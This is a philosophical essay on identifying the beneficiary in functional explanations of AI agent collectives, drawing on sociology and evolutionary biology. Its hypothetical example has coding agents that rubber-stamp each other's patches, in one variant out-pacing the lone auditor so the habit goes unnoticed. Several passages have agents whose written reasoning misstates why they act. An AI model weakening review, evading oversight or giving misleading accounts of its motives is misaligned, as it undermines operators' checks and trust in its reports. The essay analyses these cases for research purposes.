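# Who benefits? Identifying the beneficiary in functional explanations of AI collectives

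## What a functional claim says, and who might benefit

A functional explanation accounts for something by one of its useful effects. For example, one might say that zebras have stripes because stripes keep biting flies away, or that a community keeps up a ritual because it holds the community together. Biologists routinely reason this way, and so do social scientists, though they often disown the word "function". Anyone who studies AI collectives can do the same. An AI collective is a set of AI agents whose interactions produce patterns that no one agent produces alone. When such a pattern lasts, it is natural to ask what it is good for.

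A useful effect must benefit someone or something, and an AI collective has at least four possible beneficiaries. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agents and whose purposes they serve. The component agents are the individual agents, or individual runs of a model, inside the collective. The collective may also do better or worse as a whole. Finally, there may be an outside selector, such as a trainer, a grader or a market, that determines which agents or behaviours survive.

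A hypothetical software firm runs a few dozen coding agents. Each agent writes patches, which are proposed changes to the firm's code, and a patch goes into the product only after another agent has reviewed and approved it. Over some weeks, the agents get into the habit of approving one another's patches after little more than a glance, though nobody at the firm told them to. The puzzle is why the habit lasts.

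### The parts of the claim

A full answer has the form "pattern X persists because its effect F is good for party Z". At the firm, X is the habit of quick approval, and F could be that finished work goes into the product sooner. We still need to identify Z and justify the word "because".

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that F is the function of X when X is there because it does F, and F results from X's being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out his analysis and the objections to it. The difficulty is how F can explain X when effects come after their causes. Garson, a philosopher of biology, answers with the zebra example. Stripes deterred flies in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, and the effect of earlier stripes helps explain the stripes of today. Anyone who makes a functional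 claim about persistence is committed to a feedback path of this kind, in which a pattern's effect leads to the pattern being kept, copied or reinforced.

Social scientists have often left the chain out. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, gives the example of a theory that modern societies have unequal privileges because inequality gets people to fill posts that are indispensable but unattractive. Inequality may have that effect, but the theory includes nothing that connects the effect to the survival of inequality. Pettit calls this missing connection an empty black box. The social theorist Jon Elster had already made a feedback path one of his conditions for a valid functional explanation. Economists have supplied such a connection for the decision-making procedures of firms. Certain procedures raise profits, and profitable firms survive competition,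 so the procedures survive with them. Pettit doubts that many social patterns can be explained in a comparable way.

A feedback path can also exist without a beneficiary. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) repeats an old counterexample to Wright's analysis, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. Nobody would call poisoning repairers the leak's function, and nobody is better off because of it. Similarly, quick approval at the software firm might let through so many patches that the one engineer who audits the reviews never catches up, and so never notices the habit. The habit would then persist because of its effect, but there would be no beneficiary to fill in for Z.

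Pettit's own solution to the black box problem is to ask less of a functional explanation. It may explain why a pattern is resilient without explaining how the pattern arose or what has sustained it so far. In the firm, this would mean that the managers have never acted to keep approval quick but would step in to restore it if reviews slowed down. Such a claim requires a causal path that would operate if the habit faltered, and someone whose loss would trigger it, but it doesn't require any history of intervention.

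### Why a thing is there and how a system works

Much of the trouble with "function" arises because the word has two meanings, which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) distinguish in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* by the question each answers. A thing's proper function is the effect for which some process selected or reinforced it, and this answers why the thing is there. A part's role function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, whatever its history, and this answers how the system works. When someone tightens a loose screw with a knife, turning the screw is the knife's role function but not its proper function, because that is not why knives exist.

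Role functions are easy to establish. The philosopher Robert Cummins, who gave the idea its standard form in 1975, required only that a part contribute to a capacity that somebody wants to explain. The capacity can be harmful, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such as the progress of a disease. Quick approval at the firm has a role function from its first day because it keeps the queue of waiting patches short. It has another in the plans of an intruder who hopes to slip bad code past review. Both descriptions can be true, but neither gives any reason why the habit should persist. Only a claim about a proper function requires identifying a feedback path.

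Even careful readers can easily confuse the two claims. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, wrote that the division of labour produces social solidarity. The chapter *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* attributes to him the view that the division of labour exists to promote solidarity, which is a claim about a proper function. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa read him as avoiding that claim, and they can cite his rule that one must investigate the cause of a social fact separately from its function.

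Finding that a thing lacks the useful effect cited to explain it is a strong reason to drop the explanation, but finding that it has the effect is only circumstantial evidence about why it is there. If somebody measures delivery times at the firm and finds that quick approval never shortened them, because patches sat waiting for a nightly test run anyway, there is strong reason to doubt that quick approval is there because it speeds up delivery. If delivery times did fall, that gives the explanation some initial support, but quick approval could still be there for another reason.

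Philosophers have mostly taken the path to be copying, in which parents have offspring and some variants leave more descendants than others. Garson argues that lasting longer than one's rivals is enough. On this view, an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father, and so cries that way more often, has acquired a behaviour with a function although nothing has reproduced. Critics object that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet it would be odd to conclude that the purpose of hardness is to resist erosion. Garson tries to exclude the rocks by requiring that the competition take place within a properly defined population. The dispute matters less for AI agents than for philosophy of biology, because AI agents undergo both processes. People copy and delete agents, and training reinforces behaviour inside a single model. Butlin describes training as consequence-driven in the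 same sense as natural selection, because it preserves the combinations of a network's weights (its adjustable numerical settings) that have the right effects and modifies the others.

Selection can also happen outside training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes training as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but it also includes the evolution of prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, and the spread of cultural traits. It predicts that interaction with other adaptive agents will strengthen the pressure. If the firm's agents picked up quick approval after training, while their weights stayed fixed, then training rewards have not maintained it. The path must run through something that changes during use, such as the notes the agents share, the instructions the firm edits, or the firm's choice of which agent gets the next job.

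### Gaining from a pattern and sustaining it

People constantly confuse three questions about a habit: who is better off because of it, whose benefit helps keep it going, and whom the designers built the system to serve. The answers can be three different parties.

A gainer is any party that ends up better off on a stated measure because of a pattern, whether or not the gain explains the pattern. The beneficiary is the party whose gain, according to a functional explanation, helps keep the pattern in place. Opticians profit from the fact that noses hold up glasses, but they are gainers rather than beneficiaries because their profits don't help explain why people have noses.

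The designers' purpose is another separate matter. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa argue that intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a proper function, and that design is better understood as a source of new variants on which selection then acts. Their example is the Young Men's Christian Association, whose founders aimed at religious conversion. As the organisation adapted to what kept it going, it widened its membership and turned towards exercise and social activities. At the software firm, the managers set up code review to protect the firm from faulty code. An investigator who knows this still has to find out what keeps agents approving patches after a glance, a practice nobody designed.

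Here, an AI agent is "better off" when it has a higher value on a stated measure, such as its score, the number of copies kept, or how long it stays in use. This definition leaves open whether an AI agent has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it in its own right. It also does not imply that the agent wants anything. Butlin distinguishes having a function from having a goal, and gives the heart as an example of something that has a function but no goal.

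Among those measures, "copies kept" needs some care, because a beneficiary's gain has to come earlier in the causal path than the copying it helps to explain. Bulldogs have flattened faces that do nothing for their survival; breeders selected the faces because people find them pleasing. Flat faces please people, and pleased people breed more dogs with flat faces. The people's pleasure therefore helps explain why the trait persists, whereas the increase in the number of bulldogs is the persistence being explained. If an increase in copies were enough to make its bearer the beneficiary, every trait that any selector favoured would benefit its bearer by definition, and the answer to who benefits would always be the bearer.

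### One habit, four explanations

Suppose first that quick approval persists because it is good for the operator. The firm delivers features sooner and pays for less computing time per patch. For this gain to explain the habit, somebody at the firm has to respond to it, for instance by keeping the reviewing instructions that go with fast delivery and rewriting those that go with delay. The operator is then also the selector, which is probably common. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes that people often choose what to select in AI systems strategically, in their own short-term interest, to stay competitive. But a firm that selects agents may not be selecting for this habit. Suppose a manager replaces the other agents with copies of the one that writes the best code, which also happens to review laxly. Quick approval would then persist because it came with the coding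 ability the manager wanted, without being any use to the firm. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa discuss the human version, in which people imitate everything about a successful person because they cannot tell which trait led to the success, and so copy useless and even harmful traits too.

An outside selector can be the beneficiary only if it has interests. Suppose a public leaderboard ranks coding agents by the number of patches they get into a product per day, and the firm renews its contract for the agents at the top. The leaderboard has a criterion but no interests, so nothing can make it better off and it cannot be the beneficiary, even though the whole path runs through it. The gain that keeps the agents in use is their higher score. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao 2026) describes a selection environment of this sort. In its mathematical model, a testing ground that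 rewards only finished tasks favours agents that always put the task ahead of rules of conduct, whether or not anyone profits. Now suppose the selector is instead the company that trained the model and sells access to it. If customers like agents that never hold up work, if sales rise, and if the company keeps its training method because sales rose, then the company is both selector and beneficiary, in the same position as the people who like flat-faced dogs.

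Which of the component agents benefit is less obvious than it looks. A quick approval helps the agent that wrote the patch, but the reviewer spends a little effort and gets nothing from it directly. For the habit to persist because it is good for the agents that practise it, reviewers must get something in return for approving. Perhaps the agents keep a record of who approved whose work and return the favour, in which case the benefit reaches the reviewer through that record. Perhaps the firm scores each agent on reviews completed as well as patches accepted, and retrains or retires agents by that score. If neither holds, the agents that write patches benefit, but the reviewers' behaviour remains unexplained.

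"Good for the agent" is ambiguous in another way when the agents are copies of one another, and the model of Brennan and colleagues brings this out with numbers. Say that in 80 percent of periods the environment rewards approving at once, that in the other 20 percent it rewards stopping to check, and that all copies face the same conditions in any one period. (In the paper the choice lies between completing a task and observing a rule.) Copies that took the rewarded action each leave *m* successors; the rest leave none. A single copy does best by always approving at once, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. A lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time checking pays. If instead a share *p* of the copies approve at once, the lineage multiplies by *mp* in some periods and by *m*(1 − *p*) in the others, so its long-run growth rate is

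log *m* + 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 0.8. A copy that follows this mixture succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). What serves one run of the model and what serves its line of copies are therefore different habits. The result depends on the shared conditions and the all-or-nothing outcomes, as the paper acknowledges, but the ambiguity does not go away when those assumptions do. An explanation that names the component agents still has to settle whether it means runs or lineages.

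The remaining candidate is the collective. The team as a whole may well gain when agents approve patches after a glance, since more patches go through each week and fewer agents sit idle waiting for a colleague. For this gain to explain why the habit persists, the team's result has to affect whether the habit continues. The firm might run ten teams, shut down those with the lowest output and copy the best one whole. Or a trainer might give every agent the same reward, based on the team's joint output. A manager who watches a single team's output could also sustain the habit in response to it, but then the team's gain is hard to distinguish from the firm's until the two diverge. Suppose output rises while the firm loses money on faulty code. If the manager keeps the habit because output is up, the team's gain explains why it persists. If the manager ends it because of the losses, the firm's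 gain had kept it going. And if the firm runs one team, scores each agent separately and never acts on the team's total, the team can gain every week without that gain explaining why the habit persists.

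## The argument from sociology against assuming benefit to the whole

Anthropologists and sociologists of the early twentieth century often explained a custom by its benefits, usually to society as a whole. They assumed that what is useful in a social system is useful for the whole system. The American sociologist Robert Merton called this assumption functional unity and criticised it in a 1949 essay. Later writers, especially Jon Elster, asked how anyone could show that a custom persists because of its benefits, a question Merton had only partly answered. Both arguments apply to AI collectives, where it is just as easy to assume that a behaviour exists because it helps the team.

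### Society as the default beneficiary

The anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown defined the function of a recurrent activity, such as the punishment of a crime or a funeral ceremony, as the part it plays in social life as a whole, and therefore as its contribution to maintaining the social structure. The textbook unit *Manifest and Latent Function* quotes this alongside Bronisław Malinowski's definition of a custom's function as its part in an integral system of culture.

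A death removes someone from a network of kin and neighbours. The funeral brings the survivors together and renews the ties among them, so the society carries on much as before. On Radcliffe-Brown's definition, helping the society continue is the funeral's function, and the society is the beneficiary. But a funeral may also earn a fee for whoever conducts it, leave a poor family in debt for the feast, or confirm an eldest son's authority over his brothers. The definition counts these gains and losses only if together they affect the society as a whole.

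Although Malinowski started from individuals, he held that every custom, object, idea and belief fulfils some vital function, which discourages anyone from asking whom a custom harms. INFLIBNET's *Functionalism, neo-functionalism and system analysis* contrasts his view of culture as a collective response to people's biological needs with Radcliffe-Brown's emphasis on structured social relationships. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* attributes the idea of functional unity to both men and connects it with their fieldwork, Malinowski's in the Trobriand Islands and Radcliffe-Brown's in the Andamans.

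Merton thought anthropologists' fieldwork explained the mistake. Passages from the 1968 edition of his book, collected in *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, suggest that anthropologists could assume unity because they studied small societies without writing, many of them highly integrated. The assumption might be tolerable there, but it caused problems when they applied it to large societies with many groups whose interests differed.

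An AI collective can resemble the small society, since its members may all be copies of one model, started by one operator to do one job. But this common origin doesn't make it safe to assume that the whole benefits. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that it is hard to attribute a goal to a crowd and much more reasonable to attribute one to a military unit, where socialisation, rewards and punishments have brought the members into line. Thirty copies of a model may still be closer to the crowd in this respect if each earns a separate score, even though their weights are identical.

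### Merton's criticism and the political machine

Merton treated functional unity as one of three postulates that functional analysts had adopted without needing them. The second was universal functionalism, the idea that every lasting custom does something useful. Merton objected that customs also have harmful consequences, which an analyst has to weigh against the useful ones. The third was indispensability, the idea that a society could not do without the customs it has. He replied that different arrangements can meet the same need. The software firm's agents could keep the queue of patches short by approving them after a glance, but the firm could also add more reviewers, so the team's need for a short queue cannot by itself explain why the agents settled on quick approval.

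Merton's main point about functional unity was that societies are integrated to different degrees, and that an investigator has to find out how integrated each one is. He also introduced the term dysfunction for a consequence that makes a system less well adapted or adjusted. The same practice can be functional for some groups in a society and dysfunctional for others, so an analyst has to name the unit for which it is functional. Merton wanted analysts to consider individuals in different positions, subgroups and the larger society.

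Merton's best-known application was to the political machine, a type of party organisation in American cities run by a boss who dealt in favours, jobs and protection. Much of the public thought these machines corrupt, and they sometimes broke the law, so he asked how they survived. Part of his answer was that the American constitution was designed to disperse power, which left nobody with enough authority to act when people wanted something done. The boss brought that dispersed power together.

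The machine was useful to several groups. Poor residents could go to the precinct captain, its local representative, who helped them as a friend would, without the formality and social distance of a welfare worker. Railway and electricity companies wanted competition restrained, but not by a public official whose decisions voters could inspect. Gambling and vice businesses wanted the government to leave them alone. The machine also offered advancement to ambitious people who had no way into conventional careers. Gans (1972), in *The Positive Functions of Poverty*, adds that the machine was dysfunctional for many middle-class residents and for reformers.

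Merton could explain a good deal about the machine's survival without deciding whether it was good for the city. His account also contains most of a feedback path, although he did not present it as one, because each group that gained from the machine also helped to keep it running. Residents who received help could vote for the machine, and elections, as he observed, "are won in the precinct". Businesses paid the boss well for his services. Rackets, like legitimate firms, could contribute to party funds. The ambitious recruits did the machine's work. Reformers had influence too and sometimes threw the boss out, but Merton thought such victories were usually short-lived because nobody had replaced the services the machine provided.

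This suggests a more demanding way of naming the unit than Merton adopted. He proposed starting an inquiry with the provisional assumption that lasting customs have a net balance of useful consequences either for the society as a whole or for subgroups powerful enough to preserve them by coercion or persuasion. The reference to power is an improvement, because a powerful group that gains from a custom can act to keep it. But the benefit is still assumed, and an analyst who may choose between the whole society and any sufficiently powerful part of it will almost always find a candidate beneficiary.

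Even Merton treats the group as the beneficiary in his account of Hopi rain ceremonies. *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) distinguishes manifest functions, which participants intend, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. The ceremonies do not bring rain, but Merton suggests that they may strengthen the group's identity by assembling its scattered members for a common activity. This is more informative than calling the ceremonies superstition, but he does not explain how a stronger group identity leads people to hold the next ceremony. He also recommends the idea of latent function as a safeguard against concluding too quickly that a practice survives through inertia or manipulation by powerful subgroups, although such manipulation is sometimes the correct explanation.

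Gans was more suspicious of attributing functions to the whole. He preferred to identify functions for particular groups, partly because an analyst who does so is less likely to mistake what is good for a corporation's officers for what is good for the corporation. An analyst could make the same mistake about an AI collective in which one agent assigns work to the rest. If the firm's dashboard shows only the number of tasks the coordinating agent has closed, a practice that raises this number will look good for the team, even if the other agents spend their time redoing rejected work.

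As an exception, Gans allowed that two groups with opposed interests can gain from the same thing when the survival of a system they both belong to is at stake. A wage rise is good for workers and bad for management, but one that bankrupts the firm is bad for both. He noted that even this depends on the workers valuing the firm's survival, which they may not if there are jobs elsewhere. AI agents can be in a similar position. If we measure benefit by how long a model stays in use, and hundreds of other customers use the same model, closing one firm's team does the model very little harm. The firm loses its team, so its interests and the agents' diverge just where an observer would expect them to coincide.

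### The party that gains and the path back to the pattern

Elster accepted that analysts should name a group and asked for much more. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reproduce the conditions he set out in 1983. In slightly different words, an effect F that is good for group Z explains an institution or pattern of behaviour X if and only if:

1. X has the effect F.
2. F is good for Z.
3. The actors who produce X do not intend F.
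4. The actors in Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. F maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Condition 2 makes Z a gainer, and condition 5 makes it the beneficiary by also making it a link in the feedback path. Following Merton's instruction to name the unit served identifies only a gainer.

In condition 5, "passes through Z" means that Z's gain must help cause the pattern to persist. Z need not make the decision that preserves the pattern. In the leaderboard example, the firm makes that decision. If the firm would have renewed the contract regardless of the agents' scores, the agents have gained but the loop has not passed through them.

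The difference matters because a single effect usually benefits several parties. When quick approval speeds up delivery, the firm, the team and the agents that write patches may all gain. Evidence for conditions 1 and 2 then supports all three as Z, and only evidence about condition 5 can distinguish between them.

Gans's analysis of poverty lists many beneficiaries but lacks a feedback loop through which their gains would sustain poverty. He identified fifteen functions that poverty performs for the rest of American society, particularly the affluent. It supplies workers who must accept dirty and dangerous jobs at low wages, and buyers for day-old bread and second-hand clothes. It creates jobs for social workers, criminologists and social scientists, among whom Gans included himself. It also gives people slightly higher on the social scale someone to compare themselves with.

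These gains may all be real, but they don't explain the persistence of poverty equally well. Bakers who sell yesterday's bread benefit from having poor customers, but it is hard to think of anything they do as a result that keeps people poor. For farm labour, Gans describes part of how employers' gain could help keep people poor. He reported that some Southern states cut off welfare payments during the summer, when the fields needed workers. The employers' gain plausibly contributes to a policy that keeps people available for low-paid work, but confirming this would require evidence about how those states reached their decisions.

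Without the loop, a theorist can also change Z to suit whatever happened. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), a set of student comments with the instructor's replies, summarises Elster's complaint about Marxist explanations of the state. In these explanations, a policy that helps an employer make money serves the individual capitalist. A policy that restrains the employer serves the capitalist class, which has to curb its members' greed. A policy that acts against the class serves Capital, which needs the state to look legitimate. Because every possible policy has a beneficiary, no policy could count against the theory.

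An investigator studying an AI collective can find a beneficiary for almost anything an agent does. An agent that approves a bad patch can be described as helping a fellow agent, one that rejects it as protecting the team's reputation, and one that reports its author to a manager as serving the operator. Each description might be correct in a particular case, but an investigator who chooses among them after seeing what the agent did has only redescribed the behaviour. To make a claim that could turn out false, the investigator must specify the beneficiary, Z, beforehand and identify a feedback loop that would weaken if Z stopped benefiting.

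### Evidence without a known mechanism

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster was asking for too much. Cohen defended Marx's theory of history, which he believed needed functional explanations, and he distinguished why something exists from how it came to exist. He argued that we can correctly say giraffes developed long necks because long necks are useful for feeding, without saying how the usefulness produced the necks. He admitted that Marxists had not yet given a good account of how the things they explained came about, but he denied that a functional explanation is worthless without one.

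He proposed testing such an explanation against parallel cases. Suppose forty firms use similar coding agents. Quick approval shortens delivery times in some of them but makes no difference in the rest, where patches wait for a nightly test run anyway. If quick approval lasts in the first group and dies out in the second, that is decent evidence that faster delivery keeps it going. We would have this evidence even before we knew whether faster delivery has this effect through the managers' instructions, the agents' shared notes or the choice of which agents to retain.

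As the instructor in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* reconstructs it, Elster's worry about this approach was that careless functional explanations are too easy to produce, and that only an account of the feedback guards against them. A student raised a related problem about correlation. She recalled a cereal advertisement citing a finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school, when social class lay behind both the breakfasts and the marks. The instructor replied that the finding was not yet a functional claim, because it concerned what breakfast does. A functional explanation would have to show that good marks lead children to keep eating breakfast, which is the kind of feedback that concerned Elster.

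The comparison of forty firms could also mislead about whether faster delivery helps to preserve quick approval. Perhaps impatient managers tend both to abolish the nightly test run and to instruct reviewers not to dawdle. Quick approval would then last in just those firms where it speeds up delivery, even though the faster delivery did nothing to preserve it.

Harold Kincaid, a philosopher of social science, argues that researchers can handle such problems with ordinary causal testing. He splits a functional explanation into two claims, that the pattern causes the effect and that the pattern persists because it causes the effect. Researchers can gather evidence for both by comparing cases and ruling out rival causes, without knowing every intermediate step. At the software firm, they could randomly assign teams to work with or without the nightly test run while keeping the instructions the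 same. If quick approval fades only in the teams where it no longer affects delivery, impatient managers cannot explain the difference.

But neither of Kincaid's claims includes Z. The experiment would show that quick approval persists because it speeds up delivery, and faster delivery is good for the firm, the team's output and the agents that write the patches. To find the beneficiary, the researchers would have to describe the effect as a gain to one named party and vary that gain on its own. For instance, they could pay the firm a fixed fee for a few months, so that early delivery earned it nothing extra, while still scoring the agents on accepted patches. If quick approval continued as before, it would be hard to argue that the firm's earnings sustained it. If it faded, the agents' scores alone would not be enough to sustain it.

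Cohen seems right that we can have good reason to believe a pattern persists because of some effect before we know how. Elster's demand for a mechanism is more convincing once the claim names a beneficiary, Z, because parties in the same system tend to gain and lose together, and comparisons of whole systems rarely separate their gains. Where researchers can vary one party's gain and hold the others steady, they can identify the beneficiary without tracing the whole mechanism. Marxist historians could never do that with capitalism, but people who run AI agents sometimes can. Otherwise the mechanism itself is the best evidence, and researchers have to look at who responded to which gain.

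### What if the parties know?

Conditions 3 and 4 on Elster's list rule out a functional explanation when the people who produce a pattern intend its useful effect, or when the people who gain from it understand where the gain comes from. According to the instructor's replies in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, Elster wanted to keep explanations by anticipated effects apart from explanations by actual effects. If a manager orders quick approval because she expects faster delivery, her expectation explains the order even if delivery never speeds up. The explanation needs no feedback loop, and calling it functional would blur a useful distinction.

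Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call Elster's two conditions "an enormous mistake". Few social patterns have consequences that nobody involved intends or recognises. Merton had already used "latent" without distinguishing between unintended, unanticipated, unofficial and merely undisclosed effects, and the boss and precinct captains in his own example knew very well what they were doing. The conditions even exclude ordinary learning from reward, because people who repeat a rewarded behaviour usually notice the reward. They also make explanations harder to refute. If a benefit must go unrecognised, the absence of any sign that people know about it starts to look like support for the explanation, much as it would in a conspiracy theory.

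The philosopher Dorothy Emmet's reading of Merton supports the same conclusion. Turner (2014), in *Robert Merton and Dorothy Emmet*, describes her view that social structures last because they produce motives that reinforce one another. In the political machine, the resident wants help and the captain wants votes, and each gives the other a reason to carry on. People don't need to understand the whole arrangement for such a loop to work, but they generally understand their own part. If many loops depend on motives, a rule that disqualifies a pattern whenever people recognise its benefits will exclude a large share of genuine cases.

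The objection leaves intact Elster's distinction between anticipated and actual effects. An investigator should still ask which of them keeps a pattern in place, though often both do. The manager expects faster delivery, gives the order, sees delivery times fall and leaves the order in force. Her expectation explains why quick approval began, and the actual result helps to explain why it continues.

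AI agents raise more problems for the two conditions than people do, because many of them write out reasoning before they act. Suppose a reviewing agent writes that it is approving a patch quickly so that the firm can deliver on time. Another copy of the same model approves patches just as quickly but writes nothing about the firm. If the first agent's sentence counts as an intention, and the proposed function is faster delivery for the firm, condition 3 rules out a functional explanation of that agent's behaviour but not of the other's, even though both remain in service because they complete many reviews.

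Someone could reply that the sentence does not express an intention, since Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reserve intentions for humans and other animals. But then AI agents satisfy condition 3 whatever they write, and the condition excludes nothing in a collective made up of them. Condition 4 also has a problem. Suppose the firm is Z, and a manager reads the logs one morning and realises that quick approval is the reason for the early deliveries. By Elster's standard, the functional explanation fails from that morning on, although the manager now has a better reason than before to keep the habit. The 2025 objection seems right, at least for AI collectives, and conditions 3 and 4 should go.

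Dropping the assumption that a habit benefits the whole doesn't mean taking an agent's word for who benefits. Merton insisted that motives and functions vary independently, and the same applies to an agent's stated aims. Suppose the firm is losing money because its reviewers keep approving faulty patches, but it retires any agent that completes too few reviews. The reviewers may still write that quick approval is good for the firm, even though the habit persists because it keeps their own review counts up. An investigator who relied on their statements would name the wrong beneficiary, and would probably also expect the habit to stop once the agents learned about the losses.

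That expectation is easy to test. The firm could tell the reviewers that quick approval is costing it money and leave their scoring unchanged. If they slow down, the firm's interest had some influence on their behavior, and the statements were informative. If they keep approving at a glance while writing about the firm's deadlines, the statements were a poor guide to the cause. The text might even have a separate explanation. A grader that reads the agents' reasoning during training may give higher marks when it mentions the customer's interests. That separate feedback would sustain the sentence about the firm whether or not quick approval did the firm any good.

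## Why biologists stopped explaining traits by the good of the group

Mid-twentieth-century biologists often made the assumption that Merton criticised in anthropology. They explained animal habits by their value to a population or a species, and most gave this up during the 1960s and 1970s. They had an advantage over sociologists because they already agreed that the feedback path ran through numbers of descendants. Anyone who claimed a habit existed for the good of a population therefore had to explain how populations with the habit had outlasted those without it.

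### Restraint, worms and deer

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding for the good of their population. On his account, animals gauge the size of their population from certain behaviours and breed less when it is crowded. He understood that this restraint could evolve only if whole populations competed, with the restrained ones surviving and the others dying out. Within any single population, restraint tends to disappear because an animal that holds back leaves fewer young than a neighbour that doesn't.

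The American biologist George Williams replied in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. *George Christopher Williams* (Stearns, 2011) summarises his argument that selection acts much more effectively on genes and individuals than on groups or species. Williams also pointed out that a trait may benefit a group without existing for that reason, and he thought biologists should attribute an adaptation to no higher level than the evidence demanded.

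Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, repeat Williams's example of earthworms, which improve the soil as they feed. This benefits the whole ecosystem, but worms' guts evolved because they helped individual worms feed. Williams's best-known contrast is between a herd of fleet deer and a fleet herd of deer. In a herd of fleet deer, each animal is fast because fast deer escaped predators and left more young, and the herd is fast only because its members are. A fleet herd would be fast because fast herds outlasted slow ones. Measuring a herd's speed would not show which explanation is correct.

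In both of Williams's examples the larger unit gains, but the individual animal is the beneficiary. Richard Dawkins recalls in *Foxes in the Show* that professors and students used to miss this difference, as he did himself as an undergraduate. In his view, the entity whose benefit explains an adaptation is normally the gene.

### Lloyd's four questions

The argument continued for decades after Williams's book, partly because the two sides were asking different questions. Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes four in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005).

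1. What interacts with the environment as a whole, so that some things get copied more than others? She calls this the interactor. Among the deer it is the single animal, which either escapes or gets eaten.
2. What is copied? This is the replicator, usually a gene.
3. Who benefits in the long run from evolution by selection? Dawkins answers that surviving genes do. One could also say species or lineages.
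4. What has the adaptations that result?

The word "benefit" appears in the third question, but the beneficiary of a functional explanation is closer to the answer to the fourth. Calling speed an adaptation of the deer means that deer are fast because speed was good for deer. The third question is about who is still represented after a very long time. The answer could be "the genes" for every trait, so it wouldn't distinguish one functional explanation from another.

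Lloyd points out that biologists use "adaptation" in two senses. Some use it for any trait that selection has made common, such as the dark color of peppered moths. Dark moths had always existed, but they became more common when industry changed their surroundings. Others, including Williams, reserve the word for traits that look like good engineering, such as the beaks of Darwin's finches, which selection reshaped to suit particular foods. Biologists will find group adaptations wherever groups have competed if they use the weaker sense, but very few if they use the stronger one.

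### A dispute about two questions at once

Wynne-Edwards had claimed that populations were interactors and that they had adaptations. His critics attacked the two claims together as "group selection". In 1976 the British biologist John Maynard Smith proposed that the test of group selection was whether "self-sacrificing" or "prudent" behaviour was more common in species where conditions favoured group selection, with small groups, little migration and frequent extinction.

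That test would miss a process that the geneticist Sewall Wright had been describing since around 1930. In his theory, some local populations do better than others and spread their genes, but the traits that spread benefit individual organisms. The populations are interactors and have no adaptations of their own. Wright complained in 1980 that the critics had refuted group selection for group advantage and then concluded that selection among groups hardly mattered. Many people also made the opposite mistake. When they found groups acting as interactors, they concluded that the groups had adaptations.

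In 1987 Maynard Smith conceded that there had been "some semantic confusion" about the phrase "group selection" and that he might be partly responsible. To him it had come to mean that groups were isolated enough to evolve as units, "and not merely that selection acted on groups". He had been bewildered when David Sloan Wilson presented a model of selection among small groups in 1975 and called it group selection. But he still saw no reason to expect groups to evolve traits that ensure their own survival unless the groups were isolated enough "for like to beget like". He thought in 1987 that the difficulties over wording were largely over, but in 2001, commenting on Lloyd's analysis, he feared that they would not easily end.

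Whether new groups resemble the old ones depends on how they form. Early models assumed that migrants from every population mixed in a common pool, from which new groups drew their founders at random. A new group then resembles no old group in particular, and differences between groups fade. Michael Wade and others showed in 1978 that if the founders of each new group all come from one old group, the differences last and selection among groups can be effective under a much wider range of conditions. The software firm with ten teams of agents could form new teams by copying its best team whole or by mixing the best agents from all ten. A habit that only works when teammates share it would survive much better if the firm copied the whole team.

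### When a group counts as adapted

Biologists still lacked an exact statement of when a group has adaptations. Gardner and Grafen proposed one in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009). They imagine each group as an agent that chooses its characteristics to maximise its expected reproductive success, meaning the average expected number of surviving offspring per member. They then check whether this picture correctly predicts what natural selection does to the genes. If it does, biologists can justifiably explain the group's characteristics by the good of the group.

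The check consists of six links between what is best for groups and how genes change:

1. If every group is doing as well as possible, no gene is expected to become more or less common.
2. In the same situation, no new genetic variant can spread.
3. If all groups fall short of the best by the same amount, again no gene is expected to change in frequency.
4. In that case, though, at least one new variant could spread.
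5. If some groups do better than others, each gene changes as the groups' success predicts. In symbols, the expected change in a gene's average frequency *p* is cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*), the covariance across groups between group *i*'s relative success *wᵢ* and the gene's frequency *pᵢ* within it.
6. If no gene is changing and no new variant could spread, every group is doing as well as possible.

All six links hold when the members of each group are clones. Selection then has no genetic differences to act on within a group, so it can act only on differences between groups. Four links hold when members differ genetically but something suppresses competition among them, so that all have the same expected number of offspring. Link 4 fails because a better group might need several variants together, and nothing guarantees that rare variants will meet. Link 6 fails because it depends on link 4. When members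 differ and can compete, none of the links is guaranteed. A gene can then spread by helping its bearer against groupmates while the group does worse.

This separates group selection from group adaptation. Even strong selection among groups does not by itself justify treating the group as an agent with a purpose. Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing, as when honeybee workers prevent one another from reproducing, is not an adaptation of the colony, though many biologists had called it one. Group adaptation becomes possible only once competition within the group is suppressed, so policing has to come first and needs another explanation. Gardner and Grafen explain it by the interests of individual workers, which need not match the colony's.

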